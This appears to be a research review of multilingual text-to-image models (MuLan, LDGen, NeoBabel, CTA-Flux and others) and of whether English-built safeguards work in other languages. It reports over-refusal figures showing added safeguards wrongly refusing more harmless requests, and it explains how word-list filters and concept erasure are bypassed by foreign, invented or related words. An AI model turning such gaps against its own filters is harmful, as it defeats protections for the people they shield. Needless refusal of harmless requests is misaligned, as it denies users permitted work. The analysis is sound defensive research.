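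The direct route did slightly better than translation, but its lead over Amazon Translate was tiny for Chinese and German. In a related experiment, changing the random starting point alone shifted FID by about 0.04. Training on translated captions worked best for Chinese, but training each new generator took 75 hours on eight processors. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it doesn't show whether each picture matches its prompt.

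Translation can lose a word's meaning or add a wrong one. *CTA-Flux* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese word for the bird called a crane, whose English translation also means a machine on a building site. Some words have no good English equivalent, such as the Dutch "gezellig", which combines cosiness, good company and a sense of belonging (Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues, 2025). Saxon and colleagues also found translations that were wrong.

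A system can reduce such errors by keeping the original prompt as well. Li, Chang and colleagues had Marian produce 12 English translations of each prompt and combined them with the original in a small extra network:

combined embedding = 0.8 × (original prompt) + 0.2 × (summary of the translations)

The summary describes how the translations' embeddings differ from the original's, and the network learns how much weight to give each translation. Training it took only about 11,000 photographs with Chinese captions. FID for Chinese improved from 15.57 to 14.52, slightly better than the best generator trained from scratch on translated captions. Averaging all the embeddings instead worsened FID to 16.47, so the benefit depended on how the network combined the translations.

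### AltDiffusion: a multilingual encoder in place of CLIP

AltDiffusion replaces Stable Diffusion's text encoder with a version of AltCLIP, the multilingual encoder distilled from CLIP. According to *When Cultures Meet* (2025), the system supports 18 languages.

One might expect the new encoder to work immediately, since it imitates the old one. But the imitation is imperfect, and Stable Diffusion learned to draw from CLIP's own embeddings. *AltDiffusion* (2023) describes two more stages of training to correct for this, with the encoder frozen:

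1. **Concept alignment.** The developers reconnect the encoder to the image network, using images of only 256 by 256 pixels to save time and computing power.
2. **Quality improvement.** They train all the parameters of the image network on attractive images with captions in many languages, now at 512 by 512 pixels.

AltDiffusion relies on multilingual captions, even though its encoder learned most of its languages from translated text. *MuLan* (Xing, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that AltDiffusion was trained on billions of multilingual image-caption pairs and that training took at least 1,216 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

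### Does MuLan need only English captions?

MuLan takes much less compute to train. Xing and colleagues freeze both the text encoder and the image generator and train only an adapter between them, a small network with fewer than 20 million parameters. The encoder is InternVL-LLaMA, a language model that its developers had also trained to match images with captions. The adapter learns to convert the encoder's output into embeddings that the generator can use.

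For this step, the researchers used 17 million images with English captions and the standard diffusion training method. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, training took four GPU-days. They say the finished system works in more than 110 languages.

They tested it on image captions in 12 languages. "Similarity" in the table is 100 times the cosine similarity between picture and prompt, as measured by InternVL-LLaMA. The other score is GPT-4o's rating of how well the picture matches the prompt, where higher is better. The figures for other languages are averages calculated from the published results for each of the 11.

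| System | Similarity, English | Similarity, other languages | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts unchanged | 39.6 | 28.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Google Translate | 39.6 | 36.7 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, MuLan | 38.6 | 37.6 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AltDiffusion | 40.0 | 38.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PixArt-α, prompts unchanged | 39.0 | 29.0 | – | – |
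| PixArt-α, Google Translate | 39.0 | 39.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| PixArt-α, MuLan | 39.6 | 39.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Generators using MuLan scored almost as high on similarity in other languages as in English, and far higher than the same generators without it. But PixArt-α, a 2023 generator that uses T5, did just as well when Google Translate converted the prompts first. AltDiffusion's one remaining advantage was that its pictures were closer overall to real photographs, with a lower average FID of 9.1, compared with 11.8 for the PixArt-α version of MuLan.

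The results also depend on which model scores the pictures. InternVL-LLaMA is part of MuLan, so it may give higher scores to pictures made from its own embeddings. For Hindi, it gave MuLan with PixArt-α 37.2 and translation 34.7. GPT-4o scored translation higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.61 for MuLan. A separate multilingual CLIP model also scored MuLan above translation, so bias towards its own embeddings can't fully explain InternVL-LLaMA's result. Ratings by Hindi speakers would help to resolve the disagreement.

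MuLan's adapter learned from English captions alone, but MuLan also uses InternVL-LLaMA, which had already trained on LAION's image-caption pairs in many languages. The four GPU-days don't include that earlier training.

To find out how much this matters, Xing and colleagues trained the adapter with eight different encoders, always with a generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report average similarity in five languages other than English:

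| Encoder | How it learned to align languages | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mT5-xl and XLM-R Large | ordinary text training only | failed |
| M-CLIP | translated text | 33.2 |
| AltCLIP, 18 languages | mainly translated text | 33.3 |
| XLM-R Large with added alignment | translated text | 34.7 |
| Multilingual OpenCLIP | images with captions in many languages | 36.1 |
| InternVL-LLaMA | images with captions in many languages | 37.8 |

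MuLan's main results all come from the encoder in the last row. That encoder's lead over OpenCLIP could reflect a stronger language model, better training or its use in scoring the results. Comparing OpenCLIP with the three encoders trained on translations is fairer because all four have the same XLM-R architecture. OpenCLIP leads those three by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which suggests that multilingual captions help. The researchers suspect that this is because training on captions already connects each language to images, whereas after training on translations, the adapter has to make that connection itself.

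Foreign-language captions are useful but not essential, as the version of XLM-R with added alignment shows. The researchers aligned it using CCMatrix, a collection of sentences and their translations without images, then trained the adapter on English captions. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could barely interpret Russian prompts, scored 23.0 with them. If 23 is roughly the score for unrelated pictures, translated text alone closed about 80% of the gap between that score and InternVL-LLaMA's 37.8.

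The order could change in languages with few captions, where M-CLIP did better than OpenCLIP on Babel-ImageNet. Xing and colleagues also tested MuLan in 85 languages, and it clearly beat AltDiffusion in the less common ones. However, they used machine-translated prompts and used InternVL-LLaMA to judge the results.

### How can text alone align languages?

A language model can learn to connect words across languages from text alone, by predicting missing or upcoming tokens. In English, "dog" often appears near "leash" and "bark", just as "Hund" appears near "Leine" and "bellen" in German. Since the same layers process both languages, the model can save capacity by using similar internal patterns for both words. Names, numbers and the occasional translated phrase also help it connect the two languages.

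But nothing in this training requires "dog" and "Hund" to have the same embedding. A language can have the right internal structure and still be in a different part of the space, as in this invented example with two numbers per word:

| Meaning | English embedding | German embedding |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 3) | (11, 3) |
| cat | (3, 1) | (13, 1) |

The step from "dog" to "cat" is the same in both languages: add 2 to the first number and subtract 2 from the second. A language model could use this regularity to translate. But an image generator trained only on English captions draws a dog when the embedding is near (1, 3), and "Hund" is ten units away. Subtracting 10 from the first number of every German embedding would fix this. Training on translated sentences teaches an encoder to make similar corrections, though real differences between languages are much less regular.

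XLM-R behaves in roughly this way. In tests by Krasner and colleagues, it hardly ever matched a sentence with its English translation until it was trained further. In the MuLan experiment, the same kind of encoder went from failing to scoring 34.7. XLM-R had probably learned a lot about how the languages correspond, but not in a form that a simple comparison of embeddings, or an adapter trained on English, could use.

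Some large language models do better than others without a separate alignment step. BLIP3-o, an image generator from 2025, builds on a multilingual language model but was trained to generate images only on English data, according to Derakhshani and colleagues. On a test of long, detailed prompts, its larger version scored 0.80 in English and 0.50 in Hindi. Janus Pro, which they describe in the same way, scored 0.84 in English but only 0.12 in Hindi. One possible reason is that BLIP3-o's developers froze its language model, which would have preserved its ability to process Hindi, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

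### LDGen: a language model attached to an English generator

LDGen connects Qwen2.5, a multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters, to the image generator PixArt-α. PixArt-α takes embeddings from T5 as input, so Li and colleagues first trained an adapter to make Qwen's output resemble T5's. They used about 80 million image descriptions, roughly 20% of them multilingual, without the images. Because T5 handles those languages poorly, the adapter had to match Qwen's output for foreign text to T5's output for English text. The loss combined cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the embeddings, with squared difference, which compares their exact values.

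The developers then added a small network that relates the text to the image as it forms, and fine-tuned the system on 24 million captioned images, followed by 14 million more at higher resolution. They describe the result as "zero-shot" multilingual generation, meaning that the system can draw from prompts in languages it wasn't trained on. The image training did use only English prompts, but the developers had already used about 16 million multilingual texts to help align Qwen with T5.

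DPG-Bench, the test they used, consists of 1,065 long prompts and has a maximum score of 100. For comparison, they also tested Sana, which takes its embeddings directly from a language model:

| Prompt language | LDGen | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Spanish | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Russian | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Korean | 50.5 | 10.6 |
| Arabic | 50.0 | 12.5 |

LDGen's large lead over Sana in Korean and Arabic suggests that the multilingual texts helped, but the two systems also use different language models and training data. Sana did better in Spanish, so some languages may need such texts less. LDGen still scored 19 to 31 points lower in other languages than in English. Its best score outside English is about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5's English score of 61.2.

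The new encoder also affected results in English. PixArt-α scored 75.1 on DPG-Bench after fine-tuning on the same images, so Qwen and the added networks raised the score by more than five points. But accuracy on prompts for a single object fell from 95% to 88%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to having much less alignment data than was used to train older text encoders.

### NeoBabel: captions in six languages

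NeoBabel has no separate text encoder. Derakhshani and colleagues built it from Gemma-2, a multilingual language model, by adding 8,192 tokens that stand for small pieces of images to its vocabulary. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. During training, the researchers hid some of these tokens and had the model predict them from the caption and the visible tokens. To make a new picture, the model fills in the whole grid over several steps.

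They started with about 39 million images and expanded them into 124 million pairs of images and text:

1. Another AI model wrote a detailed English description of most of the images, replacing captions that were often poor.
2. Filters removed descriptions that were too short or too long, did not match the image or did not appear to be in English.
3. Translation systems converted the texts for 17 million of the images into Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. The other 22 million images kept only English text.

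About 85 million of the pairs are therefore in languages other than English, but nearly all of that text is machine-translated. This weakens one of the researchers' arguments for the design, that translating a prompt loses the meaning of a word like "gezellig". NeoBabel can have learned the word only where a translation system chose it for an English description, whereas captions written by Dutch people would show when they use it.

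The results on the researchers' multilingual version of DPG-Bench, here on a scale from 0 to 1, are much more even than those of earlier models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | English | Chinese | Dutch | French | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Janus Pro | 7 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLIP3-o | 8 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
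| NeoBabel | 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

NeoBabel had the best score in all five other languages despite its small size. In English, it trailed both larger models, although it matched BLIP3-o on a second test with short prompts about objects, colours and positions. The researchers conclude that multilingual training involves no trade-off, but showing this would require comparing NeoBabel with an English-only version trained with the same effort.

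Translating prompts into English is still a serious alternative here too. If a perfect translator turned the Hindi prompts into English, BLIP3-o would presumably score close to its English 0.80, well above NeoBabel's 0.63. But real translators make mistakes, and translating takes time. Derakhshani and colleagues report that NeoBabel runs 2.8 times as fast as a system that translates first and needs 59% less memory.

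The NeoBabel paper also tested prompts that switch from one language to another halfway through, and measured how closely each picture resembled the picture made from the same prompt entirely in English. NeoBabel averaged 0.82 when the English half came first and 0.81 when it came second. For comparison, Show-o, which hardly understands Hindi or Persian, still scored 0.73 and 0.72 because half of each prompt was in English.

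### CTA-Flux: Chinese captions for a finished generator

Gong and colleagues wanted Chinese prompts to produce pictures that fit Chinese culture, and they thought this required Chinese captions. They added a Chinese branch to FLUX.1, with Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder, and left the original generator unchanged. The training set had about a billion image-caption pairs, around 60% of them in Chinese. The captions came partly from the researchers' own Chinese collections and partly from AI models.

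In the first stage, the branch learned to generate images from text in both languages and brought its Chinese embeddings closer to T5's English ones. Once the two were close enough, the researchers relaxed part of the alignment requirement so that the Chinese embeddings could keep some differences from English. In a small trial, FID fell from 93.1 without alignment to 58.9 with it and 53.5 with the relaxed version. The second stage used only Chinese material, including material on festivals, food and traditional clothing.

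The finished system reached an FID of 20.6 with Chinese prompts, compared with 16.4 for the original FLUX.1 with English ones. English prompts sent through the new branch scored 21.6. Users can still send English prompts through the original encoder to avoid that loss.

The evidence for a closer fit with Chinese culture is mixed. The researchers used prompts that named no culture, then used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian". For pictures of people, the "Chinese" score rose from 2.00 to 2.34, but the "Caucasian" score rose more, from 4.18 to 5.22. For buildings, both scores fell by about half a point. These numbers don't support the claim that the system leans more towards Chinese culture, though CLIP's own bias towards English may affect them.

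### One prompt in several languages at once

Translating a prompt into other languages can also improve pictures for people who write in English. In *Boosting Text-To-Image Generation via Multilingual Prompting in Large Multimodal Models*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese. They gave the models all seven versions in a single prompt, with the English first and each version labelled with its language. The models needed no additional training.

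They tested Emu2-Gen, with 37 billion parameters, and Lumina-Next, which uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder. The table shows how often the pictures were correct according to AI judges:

| Test | Emu2-Gen, English | Emu2-Gen, seven languages | Lumina-Next, English | Lumina-Next, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 difficult prompts | 38.5% | 44.3% | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Colours | 35.5% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 48.9% |
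| Shapes | 35.9% | 36.3% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Textures | 39.8% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.1% |

Every score went up, but by very different amounts. Lumina-Next's gain on the difficult prompts equals about five pictures out of 200, while Emu2-Gen's gain on the 300 colour prompts equals about 35.

Mu and colleagues tested whether the multilingual prompt helped only because it repeated the request. They gave Lumina-Next several copies of the English prompt, or several English paraphrases, in the same format, and the multilingual prompt did better than both. Each of the other languages did worse than English when used alone, but adding them to the English prompt still improved the results.

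One plausible reason is that translations remove ambiguity, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. The English "bat" is ambiguous, whereas the German "Fledermaus" always means the animal. This only works if the translator picks the right meaning. A bad choice would reinforce the wrong meaning, and the researchers warn that poor translations can mislead the model.

According to Mu and colleagues, Emu2-Gen's multilingual training data was unintentional, so foreign text that nobody set out to include may be useful even to people who write only in English. The method occasionally draws things twice. A prompt for a single bear produced a large bear with a small one beside it, perhaps because the model treated the translations as separate requests.

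Gong and colleagues observed something similar with CTA-Flux. It worked best when they gave the Chinese prompt to the new branch and its English translation to the original encoder at the same time.

### Would invented words and misspellings still work?

All these experiments used real words, so we can only infer from how newer encoders work what they do with "uccoisegeljaros" or a misspelled "elefant".

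A translation program might copy an invented word unchanged or replace it with a guess. If it copied the word, the English encoder would receive the same string that DALL-E 2 did. A language model that rewrites prompts could recognise the pieces of the word and write "birds" instead. The picture would then be right even if the image generator did not link those pieces to birds.

Distilled encoders are less likely to preserve the effect. They learn to copy CLIP on ordinary sentences and their translations, which contain few invented words. XLM-R also splits text into tokens differently from CLIP. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds because it shares tokens with the names of two bird families, changing the tokenizer could remove that link. Macaronic words may be less sensitive to this change, since some of Millière's worked in two generators with different tokenizers.

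Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text with typing errors, so common misspellings should usually still work in prompts. Evocative names should too, because a model trained on thousands of German village names will probably treat "Woldenbüchel" as another one. Results for macaronic words are harder to predict. The language model may identify what the pieces mean, but an adapter trained on normal English captions may not handle the resulting embedding correctly.

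MuLan would make a good test because it can use the same frozen generator as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers could give both systems Millière's words, along with one-letter misspellings and random strings of the same length. Any consistent difference in the pictures would have to come from the text encoder or the adapter.

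## Do safeguards built for English work in other languages?

When developers improve a text-to-image model's Hindi, it gets better at drawing everything people ask for in Hindi, including pictures the developers want to prevent, but the safeguards don't automatically improve. A list of banned English words contains no Hindi, and testing a filter in English shows little about how well it works in Hindi. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out the same mismatch in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* for methods of removing unwanted content, which typically target concepts described in English.

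A model can also seem safe in a language just because it doesn't understand that language. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven image generators 30 long prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, first in English and then in Chinese. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, and a moderation service labelled them safe or unsafe. The researchers switched off all external filters to measure the generators themselves.

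With the English prompts, 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, as were 20% of those from its faster Turbo version. With the Chinese prompts, neither model produced any unsafe pictures, because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompt. The other five systems, which combine a language model and an image generator, all produced unsafe pictures at least 30% of the time in English. Two of them, Janus and VILA-U, did so 18% and 24% of the time in Chinese, so they probably understood the Chinese prompts less well, but still well enough to produce some unsafe pictures.

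Stable Diffusion's zero result is a weak safeguard because it depends on the text encoder not understanding Chinese. The model fails just as thoroughly on harmless Chinese requests, and the protection would disappear if the developers switched to an encoder that understands the language.

The same problem can distort results in English. Leng and colleagues took 50 unsafe prompts written in internet slang and made a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The moderation service labelled nearly all the damaged pictures from the unsafe prompts as safe. A safety test in any language should therefore also measure how well the model draws harmless subjects in that language, so that a failure to understand a prompt isn't counted as safe behaviour.

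### Selecting the training data

Developers can remove harmful images before training, which leaves the model with less harmful material to draw on, whatever language the prompt is in. If they search only the captions for English words, they will miss harmful images with Russian captions. They can avoid this problem by inspecting the images themselves.

Schuhmann and colleagues screened LAION-5B with two classifiers that work on CLIP embeddings, one for sexual content and the other for a broader range of inappropriate material, such as images of harm or degradation. They tried to filter out illegal images but only labelled other unsafe images, letting users of the dataset decide what to exclude. They report flagging 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million, as unsafe.

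A classifier of this kind can label an image without reading its caption, but it still depends indirectly on language. If English captions rarely mention a gesture or symbol that is offensive in one country, CLIP may not distinguish it from harmless ones, and the classifier would then miss it.

Schuhmann and colleagues warn that the classifiers will probably miss harmful images and flag some harmless ones. They add that cultures disagree about what is inappropriate, and they advise against relying on the labels to create a dataset safe enough for a commercial product.

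LAION's filter for illegal images missed some. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* that after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in LAION-5B, LAION worked with child protection groups to check the dataset against more than 16 million hashes. In August 2024, it released a version without 2,236 of the links.

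A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file or web address. The same file always gives the same code, so this check works regardless of the caption's language. But it can only find material that someone has already identified.

Even a perfectly selected dataset can't prevent every harmful image because, as Millière points out, a capable model can combine harmless subjects from its training data into a harmful scene. Strict selection also wrongly removes some images the model could have learned from. If a classifier makes more of these mistakes with pictures from non-English web pages, the model will learn less about the places those pages come from.

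### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter, a list of banned words, only matches spellings, so it misses any request whose meaning the model can recover from unlisted words. Millière raised this concern about macaronic words, but ordinary foreign words can get past the list too.

Adding translations to the list helps, but it also blocks more harmless prompts, because a banned word in one language can be an ordinary word in another. A filter that banned the English word "die" would reject a large share of German sentences, since "die" is one of the German words for "the". A developer would notice that quickly, but rarer cases are easier to miss, especially in languages nobody on the team speaks.

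The filter could detect the prompt's language and apply only the list for that language, but many prompts are too short for a language detector to classify reliably. Grammar also causes problems because a Finnish or Turkish noun has many forms. The list must include all of them or match only the beginning of the word, which would catch unrelated words.

Millière suggests a stricter rule that accepts a prompt only if every word in it appears in a comprehensive multilingual dictionary. This would stop invented words completely, but he acknowledges that it would also reject many proper names and typing errors. For example, the filter could block a prompt that names a small village or a new product.

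The rule would also block many correctly spelled words, such as new German compounds. The problem would be worst in smaller languages. The multilingual dictionary behind Babel-ImageNet had Oromo names for very few of the test's object classes, so a filter based on it would reject most ordinary Oromo prompts.

However, the rule would not catch a harmful request written in ordinary words, because all of them would be in the dictionary. It addresses invented words but not the larger problem that filters cover some languages much better than others.

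A system could instead translate each prompt into English and check the translation. Some commercial systems already produce an English version when they rewrite prompts, so this might require little extra work. One English filter would cover every language the translator can handle, but translation mistakes could mislead it. The Spanish word "esposas", for example, can mean "wives" or "handcuffs", and choosing the wrong meaning could make a harmless prompt look suspicious or a suspicious one look harmless.

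Newer filters use a model that interprets the whole prompt. In its April 2026 system card (a safety document) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks all text and images a user provides and blocks the request if any of them violate OpenAI's policies. In the September 2026 card for version 2.5, OpenAI says the monitor is a multimodal model trained to reason about what a prompt is meant to achieve.

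A monitor that uses a language model doesn't need a separate word list for each language. If it learned that "Vogel" and "bird" mean the same thing, a rule about birds can apply to both. But language models understand some languages better than others. The safest monitor would understand every language at least as well as the generator does. Using the same language model for both would help, though it could understand a request and still misjudge whether the request is allowed.

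### Removing a concept from the model

Developers can also change the generator itself so that it no longer draws a particular person, character or type of scene, which researchers call concept erasure or unlearning. This is attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove a separate filter but not a change to the model's parameters.

One method, ESD, reverses the guidance that normally strengthens a prompt's effect. For a prompt that names the unwanted concept, it trains the model to produce

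new estimate = (estimate without prompt) − η × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Both estimates on the right come from the original model, and η is positive. The second bracket is the direction in which the prompt would normally push the picture, so subtracting it pushes the picture the other way. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with w = −η.

Other methods replace the concept with a different one or change the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Their developers usually describe the concept in English.

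Suppose developers remove "bird" from a model. The removal should also affect the German word "Vogel" if the text encoder gives the two words similar embeddings, because the generator then receives nearly the same numbers for both. If the embeddings are far apart but the generator has learned to draw birds from each of them, "Vogel" might still produce birds. Close alignment between languages therefore makes harmful requests in other languages easier for the model to understand, but it should also help an English-based removal carry over to those languages.

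Moon and colleagues tested this with seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 English prompts for each concept. The researchers had 1,000 of these translated into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Automatic detectors checked whether the pictures still contained the concept.

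The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detectors found unsafe content. "Other" is the average for the five translated versions, and "disturbing" is one of the three kinds of unsafe content.

| Method | Celebrities, English | Celebrities, other | Styles, English | Styles, other | Disturbing, English | Disturbing, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.8 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 70.9 | 39.1 |
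| SLD | 1.2 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 40.8 | 7.2 |
| AC | 2.2 | 12.8 | 41.3 | 23.5 | 53.9 | 22.7 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 44.0 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 20.1 | 61.4 | 33.6 |
| SA | 0.2 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 32.6 | 17.2 |
| RECELER | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 36.1 | 10.4 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 37.2 |

Most of the figures are lower in the other languages, but this is partly because the original model understood those prompts less well. A fairer measure is the share of the concept that survives the removal:

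share remaining = (rate after removal) / (rate in the original model, same language)

For AC and artists' styles, the share remaining is 41.3 / 63.8 = 65% in English and 23.5 / 43.8 = 54% in the other languages. The share is higher in the other languages in only two of the table's 21 comparisons. This suggests that removing a concept in English usually works about as well in closely related languages.

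However, the two exceptions are large. MACE reduced disturbing pictures from 70.9% to 24.3% in English, the best result of any method, but only from 39.1% to 37.2% in the other languages. It also reduced nudity in English but not in the other languages. Someone who tested MACE only in English could have chosen it as the best protection against disturbing pictures without noticing that it hardly worked in Spanish or German.

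AC removed celebrities almost completely in English but left them in 12.8% of the pictures from translated prompts. Most of those pictures showed Taylor Swift, who still appeared in 44% of the pictures from prompts naming her, or Tom Cruise, who appeared in 38% of his. The other eight celebrities each appeared in fewer than 10%. Their names are spelled the same in all five languages, so the other words in the prompt probably caused the difference between English and the translations. AC's changes may not have covered the embedding a name gets in a Spanish or French sentence.

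Because names rarely change in translation, the celebrity and style results are also less informative about it. Mickey Mouse is an exception, because Italians call him "Topolino". The original model drew him in 34% of the pictures from Italian prompts and 73% of those from Spanish ones. The Italian rate may be lower because the translator used the Italian name. AC reduced these rates to 21% and 42%, or roughly 60% of the original rate in each language. If many of the Italian prompts did say "Topolino", the removal worked about as well for a different name as for the same one.

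All five languages use the Latin alphabet and share many words with English. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also learned very little Hindi or Arabic, so it would be a poor model for testing removal in those languages. The results may not apply to newer generators with multilingual text encoders, which can generate images of the same subject from prompts in many scripts.

Research on language models gives more reason for caution. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to make a model forget something in English, which typically had limited success when tested in other languages. The paper suggests that if two languages are only partly aligned, successfully removing something in one can leave traces in the other. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) studies how the transfer of forgetting between languages depends on how similar they are and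 how much text is available in each.

A model may also fail to answer in a language even though it still has the relevant knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers improved a great deal when the model was asked questions in one language but told to answer in the language of its additional training. The model had evidently understood the questions and found the information, but had trouble expressing it in the language of the question. In a test that uses only one language, this problem could look like successful removal.

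The comparison isn't exact, because an image generator doesn't have to answer in the user's language. But the result supports the idea that languages share internal representations, and that removing a concept in one language can affect it in others.

Even within English, a removed concept can return through related words. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), researchers removed "Van Gogh style" from a model, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that depend on the particular prompts used during removal. A translation also expresses the same idea in different words, so it can cause the same problem.

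One response is to use a wider range of text. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses a language model to write varied contexts for each concept to be removed. Developers could include translations among them, but they would have to do this for every language the generator understands. Another is to use example pictures along with the text, since pictures don't depend on a language. But according to *Beyond Text Prompts*, this can also suppress unrelated things that look similar.

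Text-based removal can damage other concepts too. The original model in Moon and colleagues' test drew a banana in eight out of ten attempts. After they removed the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, that fell to two with either ESD or SA and one with RECELER. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) is a study of this kind of damage.

ESD and RECELER removed concepts most successfully in the other languages, but they also badly damaged related ones. In a test with 100 related words per concept, the original model drew the right thing 59% of the time. This fell to 26% with ESD and 32% with RECELER, but only to 53% with AC and 54% with UCE, which left more of the unwanted concepts in place. Some of the apparent success in other languages may therefore come from damaging a whole group of related subjects rather than removing only the target.

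The related words in that test were all English, so the benchmark doesn't show whether removing Pikachu also makes it harder to generate a banana from a Spanish or German prompt. The side effects could be worse in those languages because the model already handles them less well.

### Checking the finished picture

Checking the finished picture is the safeguard that depends least on language. A request for a bird in German, in Hindi or with an invented word produces a picture of a bird, which an image classifier can check without the prompt. Millière proposes using such a classifier alongside prompt filters. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.0, where the monitor also examines each picture before the user sees it.

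Millière also suggests a way to reuse a list of banned words. The system would turn the picture into an embedding, find the words with the closest embeddings and check them against the list. If the list contained "bird", the system could block the pictures that DALL-E 2 drew for "uccoisegeljaros", even though the prompt contains no word on the list. The list could be entirely in English, since the system would match words to the picture rather than to the prompt.

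Choosing a similarity threshold for blocking pictures is difficult. Even good matches have low cosine similarities in CLIP, and a poor match may not score much lower. A low threshold would block many harmless pictures, and a high one would let unwanted pictures through. CLIP also has trouble telling some things apart, such as motorcycles and bicycles, and the difference between an allowed picture and a forbidden one can be subtler.

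Writing in a picture can also mislead the check. Millière mentions an earlier experiment in which a model misclassified an apple after researchers put a label reading "ipod" on it. By the same mechanism, the check could block a harmless health poster because of a word printed on it.

A harmless-looking picture can contain an insult or a threat as text, which a safety check can detect only if it can process the language. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) is about offensive text in generated images. This was a smaller concern with older models because much of their lettering was gibberish. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that OpenAI claims "significant gains" in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Safety checks for a generator that can produce Bengali sentences therefore need to work in Bengali.

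*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) could help measure that ability. It covers ten languages and tests vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Some examples pair a harmful written question with a harmless picture. In others, the harmful meaning is in the picture, sometimes as words printed in the language being tested. The benchmark tests how safely these models respond, not how accurately they would moderate someone else's pictures, but developers could use similar examples to check whether a monitor misses harmful text in particular languages.

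A picture alone doesn't always show whether it is harmful. For example, a realistic portrait may be harmless if the person is invented but abusive if it shows a real private individual. The prompt can provide this context, so checking the picture can't fully replace checking the prompt. Checking the picture also takes more computing power, because the system has to generate the picture before rejecting it.

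Only an image check can catch disturbing pictures generated from harmless prompts, because a prompt filter should let those prompts through. Kandinsky 2.1, for example, sometimes generated images of blood from harmless Chinese prompts. An image check can block such pictures, but the user still doesn't get the one they asked for. If this happens mainly in languages the generator handles badly, speakers of those languages will have more harmless requests refused, even if the check is equally accurate for everyone.

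### How often do safeguards block harmless requests?

Combining several safeguards catches more harmful requests but also wrongly refuses more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports both effects for GPT-4o's image generation. In one set of tests, with checks on the prompt and the picture, 3.1% of results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 10.1% of harmless requests. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe results fell to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose to 17.0%.

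The additional safeguard therefore prevented a small number of unsafe results at the cost of many more refusals of harmless requests. That may be a reasonable choice if the unsafe pictures are very harmful. But these are overall figures, and an average can hide large differences between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of harmless requests are in English and 10% in Hindi, and that the system wrongly refuses 8% of the English ones and 30% of the Hindi ones. The overall rate is

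0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%

This is almost the same as the rate OpenAI measured before the chat model could refuse, but a Hindi speaker in this example would be nearly four times as likely to have a harmless request refused. The rate of unsafe results can hide a similar difference.

To find languages where safeguards work less well, developers need to report how often the safeguards miss unsafe content in each language, how often they block harmless content, and how well the generator follows harmless prompts. The third figure helps interpret the other two. If Hindi prompts produce hardly any unsafe pictures, the safeguards may be working well, they may be blocking almost everything, or the generator may not understand Hindi.

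The test prompts also need to come from people who speak the language. Translated English prompts are useful for comparing languages because the requests are the same in each. But they can't include insults, symbols or slang that have no English equivalent, and they may miss harmless expressions that look alarming when a system translates them word for word. A filter could do well on a translated test and still make many mistakes with the prompts people actually write.
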